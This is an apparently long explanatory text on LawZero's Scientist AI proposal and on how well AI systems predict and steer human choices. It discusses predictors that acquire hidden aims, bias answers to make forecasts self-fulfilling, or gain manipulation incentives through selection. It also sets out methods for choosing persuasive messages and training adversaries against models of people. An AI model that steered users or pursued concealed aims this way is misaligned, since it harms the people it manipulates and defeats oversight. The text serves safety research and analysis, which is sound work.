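Path-specific training keeps a system's decisions from affecting its score through people's preferences. The developers of a pure predictor can try to go further and train it so that nothing its answers cause affects its score. Scientist AI, which LawZero's researchers proposed in 2025 and Bengio and colleagues set out formally in 2026, is a detailed plan for doing this. The plan has to block two sources of motive. A predictor trained on human writing may pick up its writers' aims, and a predictor rewarded for the effects of its answers may learn to produce those effects.

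### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so a model trained on a swindler's letters learns to continue such letters. The developers of Scientist AI would first turn the text into records of events, a step they call contextualization. Each record is either a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement) or a communication act, which states that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Nearly everything people write becomes a communication act. In one of the paper's examples, the dataset records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This record is true even though the FAQ's claim is false.

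The truth of the claim then becomes a latent variable, meaning that nobody observed it and the predictor has to infer its probability. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes reasons why the source made the claim. One of these must be that the claim is true. The predictor assigns a probability to each reason.

Suppose a manipulative seller writes that a supplement cures insomnia, a claim the predictor had given a 5% chance of being true. If sellers write such things 90% of the time whether or not they are true, the probability stays at 5%, even after a thousand more sellers write the same thing. But if a laboratory would report a cure 90% of the time if the supplement worked and 10% of the time if it didn't, its report would raise the probability to about 32%. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Scientist AI* about an internet flooded with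 claims that the Earth is flat. A predictor trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make those claims, and need not come to agree with them.

The seller's text is still informative, but mainly about sellers and their customers. From many such records, the predictor can learn which appeals work on whom, so it can accurately estimate how likely a sleepless pensioner is to pay after reading a particular letter. The predictor represents the seller's plan as an explanation of what people have observed, much as a medical textbook represents a disease. It would have the plan as its own only if it chose its answers to bring about the payment, and contextualization gives it no examples of this to imitate.

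The method is supposed to preserve the predictor's knowledge of how manipulators write. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Scientist AI predictor could reproduce a language model's next-word probabilities, because a user can ask it how likely a given text is to continue with a given word. They consider this a requirement for a competitive system but have not tested it. If they are right, anyone who phrases the question correctly could get from the predictor whatever a language model has learned about influencing people.

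Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm. The boundary between communication acts and verified facts is also less firm than it sounds. The formal paper treats scientific theories that someone has communicated as communication acts, but gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. LawZero's plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among the factual statements. Few people would object to either example, but findings about human behaviour are much less certain. If a labelling program marked a doubtful finding as a fact, the predictor would treat it as something observed. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and propose data checks and wider uncertainty to deal with them.

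### Training towards a fixed target

One of LawZero's sample queries is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the predictor answers 0.05. Training pushes these answers towards a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and a body of evidence. In symbols, the target for a statement y in context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

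where P₀ is the prior, a broad set of starting probabilities that favours simpler explanations, and Dₙ is the fixed dataset of n records. The training loss is zero only if the predictor gives exactly this probability for every query.

Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest in the narrow sense that they depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models under consideration, and not on any preference about what happens next. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the data may be thin or the prior poor. The predictor also only approximates the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly at this scale, and the paper's accuracy claims hold in the limit of ample data and computation.

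Consequence-invariant training removes the predictor's stake in its answers. Under this rule, no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or because of what anyone predicts or wishes they would cause. The rule covers the loss, the way training updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. RLHF breaks it because its reward depends on how an answer affects the person who rates it. Fornasiere and colleagues give a subtler case. A classifier trained simply to fit its observations has no preference between categories, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one category double weight.

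The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for misjudging how a viewer would react to a recommendation, but not for causing a reaction that somebody dislikes. It also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out any scheme that needs several coordinated answers.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

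Forecasts about people often influence what those people do, an effect researchers call performative prediction. A bank's estimate of a client's creditworthiness determines her interest rate, and the rate then changes her finances. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses this example and treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating, because drivers avoid a road where they expect a jam. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that no authoritative economic forecast could be valid, since publishing it would alter the economy. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how later scholars answered him by showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast equals the outcome it causes.

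More than one forecast may be accurate if shown to the viewer, in which case accuracy does not determine which one the predictor gives. Suppose the video platform shows the viewer its forecast of whether she will finish a long serial as a "match" score. If the score is at least 50%, she gives the serial a proper try and finishes it with probability 0.95. If the score is lower, she finishes it with probability 0.2. A forecast of 95% would therefore be correct if she saw it, and so would a forecast of 20%.

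A forecaster that the company scores afterwards would still do better by announcing 95% than 20%. A correct forecast of probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. Training on this score would therefore favour announcing 95%, and the viewer would come to like serials because the training favours forecasts that make her easier to predict. This would happen even though nobody rewarded watch time and the forecaster never said anything false. LawZero compares the problem to a footballer playing for Brazil who wants to predict the result of the match. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly on purpose.

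Much research on performative prediction has a different aim from LawZero's. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. This aim suits a lender whose rates affect repayment, but in the viewer's case it would favour the 95% forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that a firm whose predictions have enough influence can steer whole populations towards outcomes more profitable for it. Perdomo (2025) also gives a mathematical reason not to rely on accuracy alone. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

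Scientist AI removes the later score. Training uses only records that already exist, so the predictor is not rewarded for the viewer's reaction to its forecast. Its developers still want it to predict how she would react, so they train it on questions such as "If the system were to answer 95%, how likely is she to finish the serial?" The answers describe the effect of releasing each possible forecast, but they don't make training favor any one of them. If the company later observes what she did, it may add this to the dataset for a future training run as an ordinary record. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these counterfactual questions is an open problem.

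Even with perfect answers, something has to choose between 20% and 95%. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest releasing the forecast that commits least about the future, which here would be 20%. Either way, a rule outside the predictor makes the choice. This is better than leaving it to whatever training happened to reward, but it is not neutral, because the rule settles what the viewer will come to like.

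Bengio and colleagues also define disinterest mathematically. They consider every way of relabelling future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives each relabelled question the same probability as the original. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals whatever probability the predictor announces between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could drive the counter to +10 and hold it around there by announcing 75% whenever the counter is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above.

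The definition rules this out. Left and right are mirror images under the prior, so any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. The definition still allows holding the counter at zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

Human preferences seldom come in symmetrical pairs like these. A taste for serials and a dislike of them usually differ in likelihood and consequences, so this kind of symmetry may be little help in judging whether a forecaster is steering a viewer towards one. Bengio and colleagues accept that the definition gives neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even, and that the property is hard to test from outside. They require the property of the training process rather than of each predictor it produces, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors anyway.

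### Platforms that make their predictions come true

A company can have a motive to make forecasts come true even if its predictor has none. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurer. The two firms agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. To demonstrate its product, the platform gives the insurer week-ahead predictions of this app use for a sample of drivers. During the week, it varies the number and type of notifications it sends each driver to bring their behaviour closer to the prediction. The insurer then compares the predictions with the outcomes and finds them impressively close.

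Shmueli and Tafti work out where the improvement comes from. Without any interference, the expected squared error of a prediction for drivers of a given type is

σ² + Bias² + Var.

Here σ² is the random variation in what drivers do, Bias is the drivers' true average minus the model's average prediction, and Var measures how much the prediction depends on the particular training sample. If the platform modifies behaviour, the error becomes

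σ̃² + (CATE + Bias)² + Var,

where CATE (the conditional average treatment effect) is the average change that the platform causes in these drivers, and σ̃² is the variation that remains.

Suppose the model predicts that drivers of a certain type will use the app for 30% of their driving time, but they would average 20% if left alone. The bias is −10 points and adds 100 to the squared error. Notifications that raise usage by 10 points remove this part of the error completely, and any rise of less than 20 points reduces it. The error falls further if the notifications also make drivers more alike, because that shrinks σ̃². The notifications can therefore make a poor model look accurate and lead more people to look at their phones while driving.

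The insurer wanted to avoid risky drivers, but the platform has made some drivers risky. Shmueli and Tafti argue that the insurer would be unlikely to discover this by running its own randomised comparison, because random assignment would spread the affected drivers across both groups and the effect would cancel out. Once the insurer bought scores for drivers the platform had not nudged, the scores would probably be less accurate.

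The scenario is invented, and Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. But they show that it needs no unusual technology. Platforms already use reinforcement learning to choose notifications, and a team could set it to minimise prediction error through malice, short-sightedness or a mistake. Consequence-invariant training would not protect the drivers, because it only removes the predictor's stake in its answers. The platform's predictions are fixed before the week begins, and a separate learning system pushes the drivers to match them.

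### Motives that appear when results decide what survives

A predictor can also regain a motive without any change to its loss, if someone selects among predictors by how well they perform in use. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this happens and distinguishes an incentive that is merely present, because some behaviour would improve performance, from one that the training method reveals to the learner. An incentive can be present for years without affecting the learner's behaviour, and a change to the training method may then reveal it.

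In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero. The best forecast for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The false forecast adds about 0.25 to the squared error, but it removes the whole variance of the other number from the next step's error. Over repeated steps, a false forecast for one number therefore reduces total error whenever the variance of the other is greater than 0.25.

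Learners trained by standard gradient descent passed the test, because gradient descent adjusts each forecast to reduce the present error, and the benefit of the false forecast arrives only on the next step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which copies of the best learners periodically replace the worst, as in the simulated content platform that Farquhar and colleagues borrowed from them. The loss function stayed the same, but many learners now made the false forecast. Those that happened to do so had an easier environment to predict when the learners were compared, so they were copied more often.

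On that platform, recommenders selected in this way made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Both settings are artificial, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into each. The experiments show that a reward for accuracy can become a reward for changing people when an outer layer of selection uses the later results.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between saved versions of the predictor by measuring errors after release, and require them to compare versions on fixed data instead. Their definition also excludes any loop in which the results of deployment influence the selection of future predictors. This is a lot to ask of an organisation, because people ordinarily judge forecasters by whether their forecasts came true. A company that kept the product line with the best record in use would be running a slow version of population-based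 training, with its managers as the outer layer, and inspecting the training code would not reveal it.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

A trained predictor might still have goals even if training never rewarded it for influence. Training passes through a huge number of imperfect networks, and one of them might contain an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues an aim nobody trained it to have. Such a network could answer most questions well and bias a few answers to serve that aim. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, but do not claim to rule it out.

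They begin by having designers name a harmful event, H. The scaffold checks each answer with the predictor itself and withholds it if the predicted risk is too high, a check known as the guardrail. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this check, releasing its answers would raise the odds of H by more than a set amount compared with never answering. The central result is that at every step of training

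chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose we draw a vast number of networks at random, as at the start of training, and sort them into narrow bands by their loss. Networks in the same band are about equally far from the ideal posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies this fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

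Within each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average across the bands, so it has the same bound. This proof is short, and all the difficulty is in showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. This would take a long period of gradual influence, with the predictor wrongly passing many replies to each user. They suppose 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors. If one network in a hundred within a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent,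 the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration may still be misleading. A network uses the same weights for every query, so a single misconception can produce thousands of matching errors. A predictor that consistently underrated the harm of flattery would pass flattering replies to all 100 users. If one network in a hundred had that misconception, the relevant fraction would be close to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues note a similar possibility in the appendix, where they say that such networks can be much less rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which networks can vary a great deal with little effect on the loss. The size of R_shell depends heavily on how far the errors of real networks share causes, which is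 an empirical question.

Bengio and colleagues are clear that they need dangerous networks to be rare at each level of loss, not just among random networks as a whole. R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous networks in any band of loss, including bands with very low loss, where every network is a good predictor. So it also doesn't help much that a randomly initialised network is too incompetent to manipulate anyone.

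The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. If training contains no signal about what answers cause, nothing in it directly favours dangerous networks over harmless ones with the same loss. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that affects training, such as the size of their gradients. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that selecting learners by later results would make C_bad large. In their two-number test, this selection changed which learners survived without any change in the loss they were trained on.

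Neither number can be computed directly. Bengio and colleagues propose testing their claim about R_shell by searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. They list this search among the remaining tasks, along with tests of contextualization and of whether the predictor understands factual statements as intended. The two papers make a theoretical case, though Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that LawZero was evaluating each component at increasing scales.

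Readers who doubt C_bad can rely on a weaker result that does not use it. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so if the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, the trained predictor will eventually be safe too. The result does not cover predictors released before that point. It also requires that individually acceptable answers do not add up to harm, which is the concern with gradual influence on a person. The paper says that designers have to check or assume this condition for each use.

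Both results are also limited because they measure danger by the probability of H under the ideal posterior, not by how often H would really happen. If the dataset contains too little about how flattery harms people over several months, the posterior may give H a low probability for a flattering chatbot. A predictor that matched the posterior would then count as safe, and the bound would hold even though users were harmed.

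The predictor's explanations offer some further protection. The Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor has to assign each a probability, so an aim should be harder to hide. Bengio and colleagues concede that this protection is only partial, since a network may hold beliefs that are never put into words.

The guarantee covers only misalignment that arises within the predictor. It does not cover "misuse by humans who intentionally deploy an honest SAI Predictor in harmful ways" or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also excludes hostile queries, groups of interacting predictors, and mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The video platform's analyst could therefore run the same search with a predictor that meets every condition of the theorem.

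## How accurately AI systems predict what people will do

The analyst who searched ten thousand video sequences relied on the forecaster to predict the viewer's behavior accurately. If its forecasts had been poor, the search would have returned a sequence that had little effect on the viewer. How much a predictor helps someone manipulate people therefore depends on its accuracy, especially in predicting what people would do in response to someone's actions.

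### A correct forecast that is useless for steering

Suppose the platform has 1,000 users and half of them are fans of serials. Fans finish a serial 70% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. Reminders make no difference to either group, but the platform has sent them to 400 of the fans and 100 of the others. Of the 500 users who got a reminder, 300 finished the serial. Of the 500 who didn't, 150 finished.

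A predictor trained on these records will correctly forecast a 60% chance of finishing for a user who got a reminder and 30% for a user who didn't. If the analyst concludes that reminders double the rate and sends one to everyone, 450 of the 1,000 users will finish, the same number as before.

The forecast described what usually accompanies a reminder, but the analyst needed an interventional prediction, meaning what would happen if the platform sent one. In causal notation, P(finish | reminder) is 0.6, but P(finish | do(reminder)) is 0.45, where "do" means that someone sets the value from outside. The 60% figure is enough for someone who only wants to sort people, as a lender or insurer does, but changing what people do requires the 45% figure and the matching figure for no reminder, which is also 45%.

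Randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the reminder. Accurately predicting the results of these experiments is therefore better evidence that an AI system can steer people than accurately predicting their survey answers.

### Choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one of the broadest attempts to predict individual choices. The researchers built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten as plain text. In these experiments, about 60,000 participants made more than ten million choices, for example between slot machines or lotteries. They trained the model to predict only the words that recorded a participant's choice.

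Researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. They measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice a person actually made. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised models from cognitive science 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur gave people's actual choices an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

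Centaur also kept its lead when tasks differed somewhat from those in its training data. It had trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted choices well when another study presented the same task as a story about magic carpets. It also predicted choices well in a task with three slot machines after training on similar tasks with two. The improvement over Llama was smaller in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. By the same conversion, Llama scored about 15% and Centaur about 19%.

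Centaur's forecasts are closer to predictions about interventions than forecasts from a platform's ordinary records would be, because experimenters set the options. A model that predicts choices between lotteries with various payoffs also predicts how changing the payoffs would affect those choices. But these are narrow interventions in short tasks, and most are very different from an attempt to change somebody's mind.

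Critics have objected mainly to the claim that Centaur explains human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur offers no mechanisms of cognition and could in principle model any behavioural data, even data that people did not generate. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model works as their minds do. These objections are serious for Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for manipulation, because a manipulator can use a forecast without knowing why it is right. The lack of a mechanism would matter if it made the forecasts fail in unfamiliar situations.

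More varied training data may improve these predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. In studies the model had never seen, this training brought its predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's real answers.

### Simulating particular people

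A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person, usually made by giving a language model what the person has said about themselves and instructing it to answer as they would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 US adults. Each participant talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys, economic games with real money and five published experiments. Participants repeated the surveys, games and experiments two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's own responses were.

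In the best-known figure from the 2024 results, which *Twin-2K-500* (2025) cites, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. That figure is now out of date. The current version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and excludes survey questions that largely repeat something from the interview.

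| Measure | Simulation from demographics | Simulation from interview and surveys | People themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% on retest |
| Correlation with personality scores | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 on retest |
| Average error in money games, on a 0–1 scale | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 on retest |
| Spread of survey answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
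| Average correlation between pairs of survey answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Figures like 85% sound better than they are, because giving everybody the sample's most common answer matches 59.3% of survey answers, which is already 75% of people's own consistency (79.5%). A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a simulation closes. A simulation based on the interview alone matches 69.4% of answers, which closes half the gap, and one based on both the interview and surveys closes about two thirds.

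An operator may not need a two-hour interview to predict someone's attitudes fairly well. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model finds some answers stated in the transcript and infers others, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The exception was the money games, where the interviews and surveys predicted no better than guessing the average choice for everybody, which would have given an error of 0.28. The simulated people also made choices closer to the most profitable ones than the real people did. For anyone hoping to influence spending, this result matters more than the survey answers, because what people say about themselves seems to be a poor guide to what they do with money.

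*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results for digital twins. It covers 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, many of them new, on 1,784 people who had earlier answered over 500 questions about themselves. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and then completed the new studies in their place. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, while simulations from demographics alone scored 0.746 and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between twins and people was about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' average answer to a question was roughly as accurate as the average from ten real people.

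The two studies' results differ partly because their questions differed. Park and colleagues' survey questions covered many of the same topics as the interviews and surveys behind their simulations. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions were on topics outside the data behind the twins, such as how people react to hiring algorithms. Newer models did not obviously help with these questions. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation was still only 0.232. Centaur was a worse basis for twins than GPT, although Peng and colleagues note that its older underlying Llama model or their formatting may be the reason.

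### Where simulated people go wrong

Simulated people vary less than real people. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers were less spread out than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins resembled a generic persona more than the people they were meant to simulate. Park and colleagues found the same problem in simulations built from demographics, which agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the actual person rose to 73%. The improved simulations still tended to make people's odd combinations of views too coherent, as the correlations between answers in the table show.

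Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points when the model used only demographics and 5.2 points when it used interviews and surveys. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered when retested, so part of the apparent bias may come from some people being less predictable. The gap for religious attendance, by contrast, grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

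Some errors concern how people respond to technology. Peng and colleagues' digital twins rated online targeting as less intrusive than the people they simulated did, and were more likely to choose what to watch in order to influence later recommendations. A platform that tested a manipulative feed on such twins would underestimate how much its users minded the feed and overestimate how well they could defend themselves against it.

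A model can also get good results by remembering experiments it has read about. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment, which the model had probably read about, but not in a new version. A test that uses only famous experiments is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on a new message or product.

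### Forecasting what an intervention will do

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 predicts the effects of interventions, using 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated how people would answer under each condition, and the difference between the simulated answers gave the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

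The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, makes more restrained claims. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and finds that GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before the model's training data ended, so memorization doesn't explain the result. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes.

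A manipulator can pick the most effective message even if its model exaggerates every effect, as long as the model ranks the messages correctly. Suppose three messages would raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model forecasts 5, 10 and 15. A planner using these forecasts would still choose the best message, and the exaggeration would mislead it only about whether that message is worth sending. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a very small sample of five experiments. Simulations based on interviews and surveys inflated the effects almost fivefold, but the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones.

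*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that a model can imitate people's answers well and still get effects wrong. It uses an experiment that tested 11 interventions meant to influence attitudes and behaviour on climate change, with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models predicted individual answers about as well as standard regressions, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale against 23 to 24. But their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, at around 9 points against 4.

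When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from similar people, individual predictions improved, but errors in predicting effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in predicting the effect on behaviour rose from 8 to 44 points.

The behaviour was a task in which participants could work to have up to eight trees planted. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with doing this work. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values to beliefs to actions. The interventions that most increased real people's belief were also no more likely than the others to increase planting. A campaigner who trusted the simulation might choose the message that changed the most minds and find that hardly anyone did more as a result.

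Li and Ji tested small models that were already dated. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) got considerably better results with current models. She gave them the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised. The models forecast each effect directly, without web access, rather than simulating participants. She compared the forecasts with results that became public only after each model's training data ended.

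OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that used the average effect in the other papers. The improvement over the benchmark is better evidence of predictive skill than the small error, because most of the real effects were small too. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Astra was only slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, which had a mean squared error of 0.023.

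The forecasts included useful estimates of uncertainty. For five of the six models, the 80% prediction intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results, and errors tended to be larger when the intervals were wider. A planner could use the interval widths to avoid actions whose effects the model cannot predict well.

Vivalt's sample may overstate the models' accuracy, because studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Longer plans tended to go with smaller errors. Nobody has compared her direct method with simulated participants on the same questions, so it isn't clear whether the method, the newer models or the subject matter explains why her results look better than Li and Ji's.

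### Changes that last

Forecasting one choice, or the average effect of one programme, falls short of forecasting how a viewer's tastes will change over several months. Survey experiments usually question people shortly after they see a message, so a model can predict their answers correctly without being able to predict whether the effect will last. Vivalt's questions include outcomes at different times, but her headline figures combine them, with no separate accuracy figure for lasting change.

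Centaur came closer to forecasting a process when Binz and colleagues fed its own choices back to it, so that each simulated choice depended on earlier ones. In a slot-machine task, it earned about as much as people did and explored the machines in a similar way. But people's goal throughout that task was to win points, so the test didn't cover changes in what people want.

Lasting change is also hard to measure in one person. Park and colleagues' participants answered about one survey question in five differently after two weeks, although the researchers had not tried to change their minds. If a feed permanently changed the tastes of three viewers in a hundred, it would be hard to tell them from viewers whose answers vary anyway. But a platform with a million viewers could clearly detect the change by randomly keeping some of them on a different feed and comparing the two groups' averages.

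## How predictions about people become a plan for changing their choices

Someone with a good enough predictor needs very little else to start changing people's choices. Suppose the video platform's forecaster can answer interventional questions, and a viewer is about to cancel her subscription. The company wants her to renew, so an engineer writes a program that does the following:

1. List the messages the company could send her.
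2. For each message, ask the forecaster how likely she is to renew if the company sends it.
3. Send the message with the highest probability.
4. Add her reply to the record of the conversation, draw up a new list, and return to step 2 until she renews or leaves.

The program sends the message a that maximizes P(renew | do(a), h), where h is the conversation so far. The company's goal is in the program, which specifies renewal as the outcome and selects the message with the highest probability. An employee could do the same planning more slowly by reading the probabilities and picking the highest by hand. A consumer group could put the same questions to the same forecaster to learn which messages to warn people about.

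This program picks the best next message without working out where the conversation might lead. Comparing whole conversations is much harder, because 20 possible messages at each of seven turns make about 1.3 billion sequences, before counting the different replies she might give. Engineers can avoid most of this work by training a second system to play against the human model, as in some of the experiments below.

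### How much selection adds

Suppose the company's possible messages would get an average of μ = 10% of viewers like her to renew, with a standard deviation of σ = 2 percentage points between messages. The forecasts have a correlation of r with these true rates. If the program picks the highest forecast among n messages, the chosen message has an expected true renewal rate of

μ + rσmₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

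The formula assumes that the true rates and the forecasts are jointly normal. Then a message whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast has an expected true rate of μ + rσz. The highest of n forecasts is on average mₙ standard deviations above the average forecast, so the message with that forecast has an expected true rate of μ + rσmₙ. The value of mₙ is about 1.5 for 10 messages, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

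| Messages compared | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| 100 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 11.5% | 13.9% | 17.7% |

When choosing from 100 messages, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.5 raises renewals from 10% to 12.5%. That is a small change for one viewer, but it adds 25,000 renewals per million viewers. Here, improving accuracy helps more than adding messages, since a perfect forecaster choosing from ten messages does about as well as the 0.5 forecaster choosing from a thousand.

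The spread between messages matters as much as accuracy does. If σ were half a point, the 0.5 forecaster would get only 10.6% from 100 messages, because the messages would all work about equally well. A hundred paraphrases of one appeal also count as far fewer than a hundred independent messages. When n is large, the result depends on the far end of the distribution, where the assumption of normality is least certain. A few messages might work far better than a normal distribution predicts, or there might be a limit to how well any message can work.

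### Choosing in the other direction

If the program chose the message with the lowest of 100 forecasts instead of the highest, the 0.5 forecaster would lead it to a message with an expected renewal rate of 7.5%. That message may be weak only because it is dull or unclear, so it isn't necessarily the least manipulative one.

A hospital that wanted to describe an operation fairly could use the predictor to estimate how many patients would agree to it after reading each wording, and how many would agree if they saw both the survival rate and the death rate and had a day to think. Suppose 70% would agree under these better conditions, 80% after reading wording A, and 71% after reading wording B. The hospital should use wording B because it influences patients' choices less. A clinic that earns money from each operation would use the same numbers to pick wording A.

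Somebody still has to decide what counts as better conditions. But the predictor doesn't need any change to serve either purpose.

### Training an adversary against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained the predictor and the planner separately. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's next choice in a simple game, using records of people who had played it under ordinary conditions. They then froze this human model and trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against the model and rewarding it whenever the model did what the researchers wanted. The adversary played against real people only after this training, because learning from them directly would have taken far too many games.

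In the first game, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would be rewarded. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, and it tried to make people prefer one square. The human model was built from data on 484 earlier players. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose its target square 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. In simulation against the model, the figure was 76.4%, so about three quarters of the bias above 50% carried over to people.

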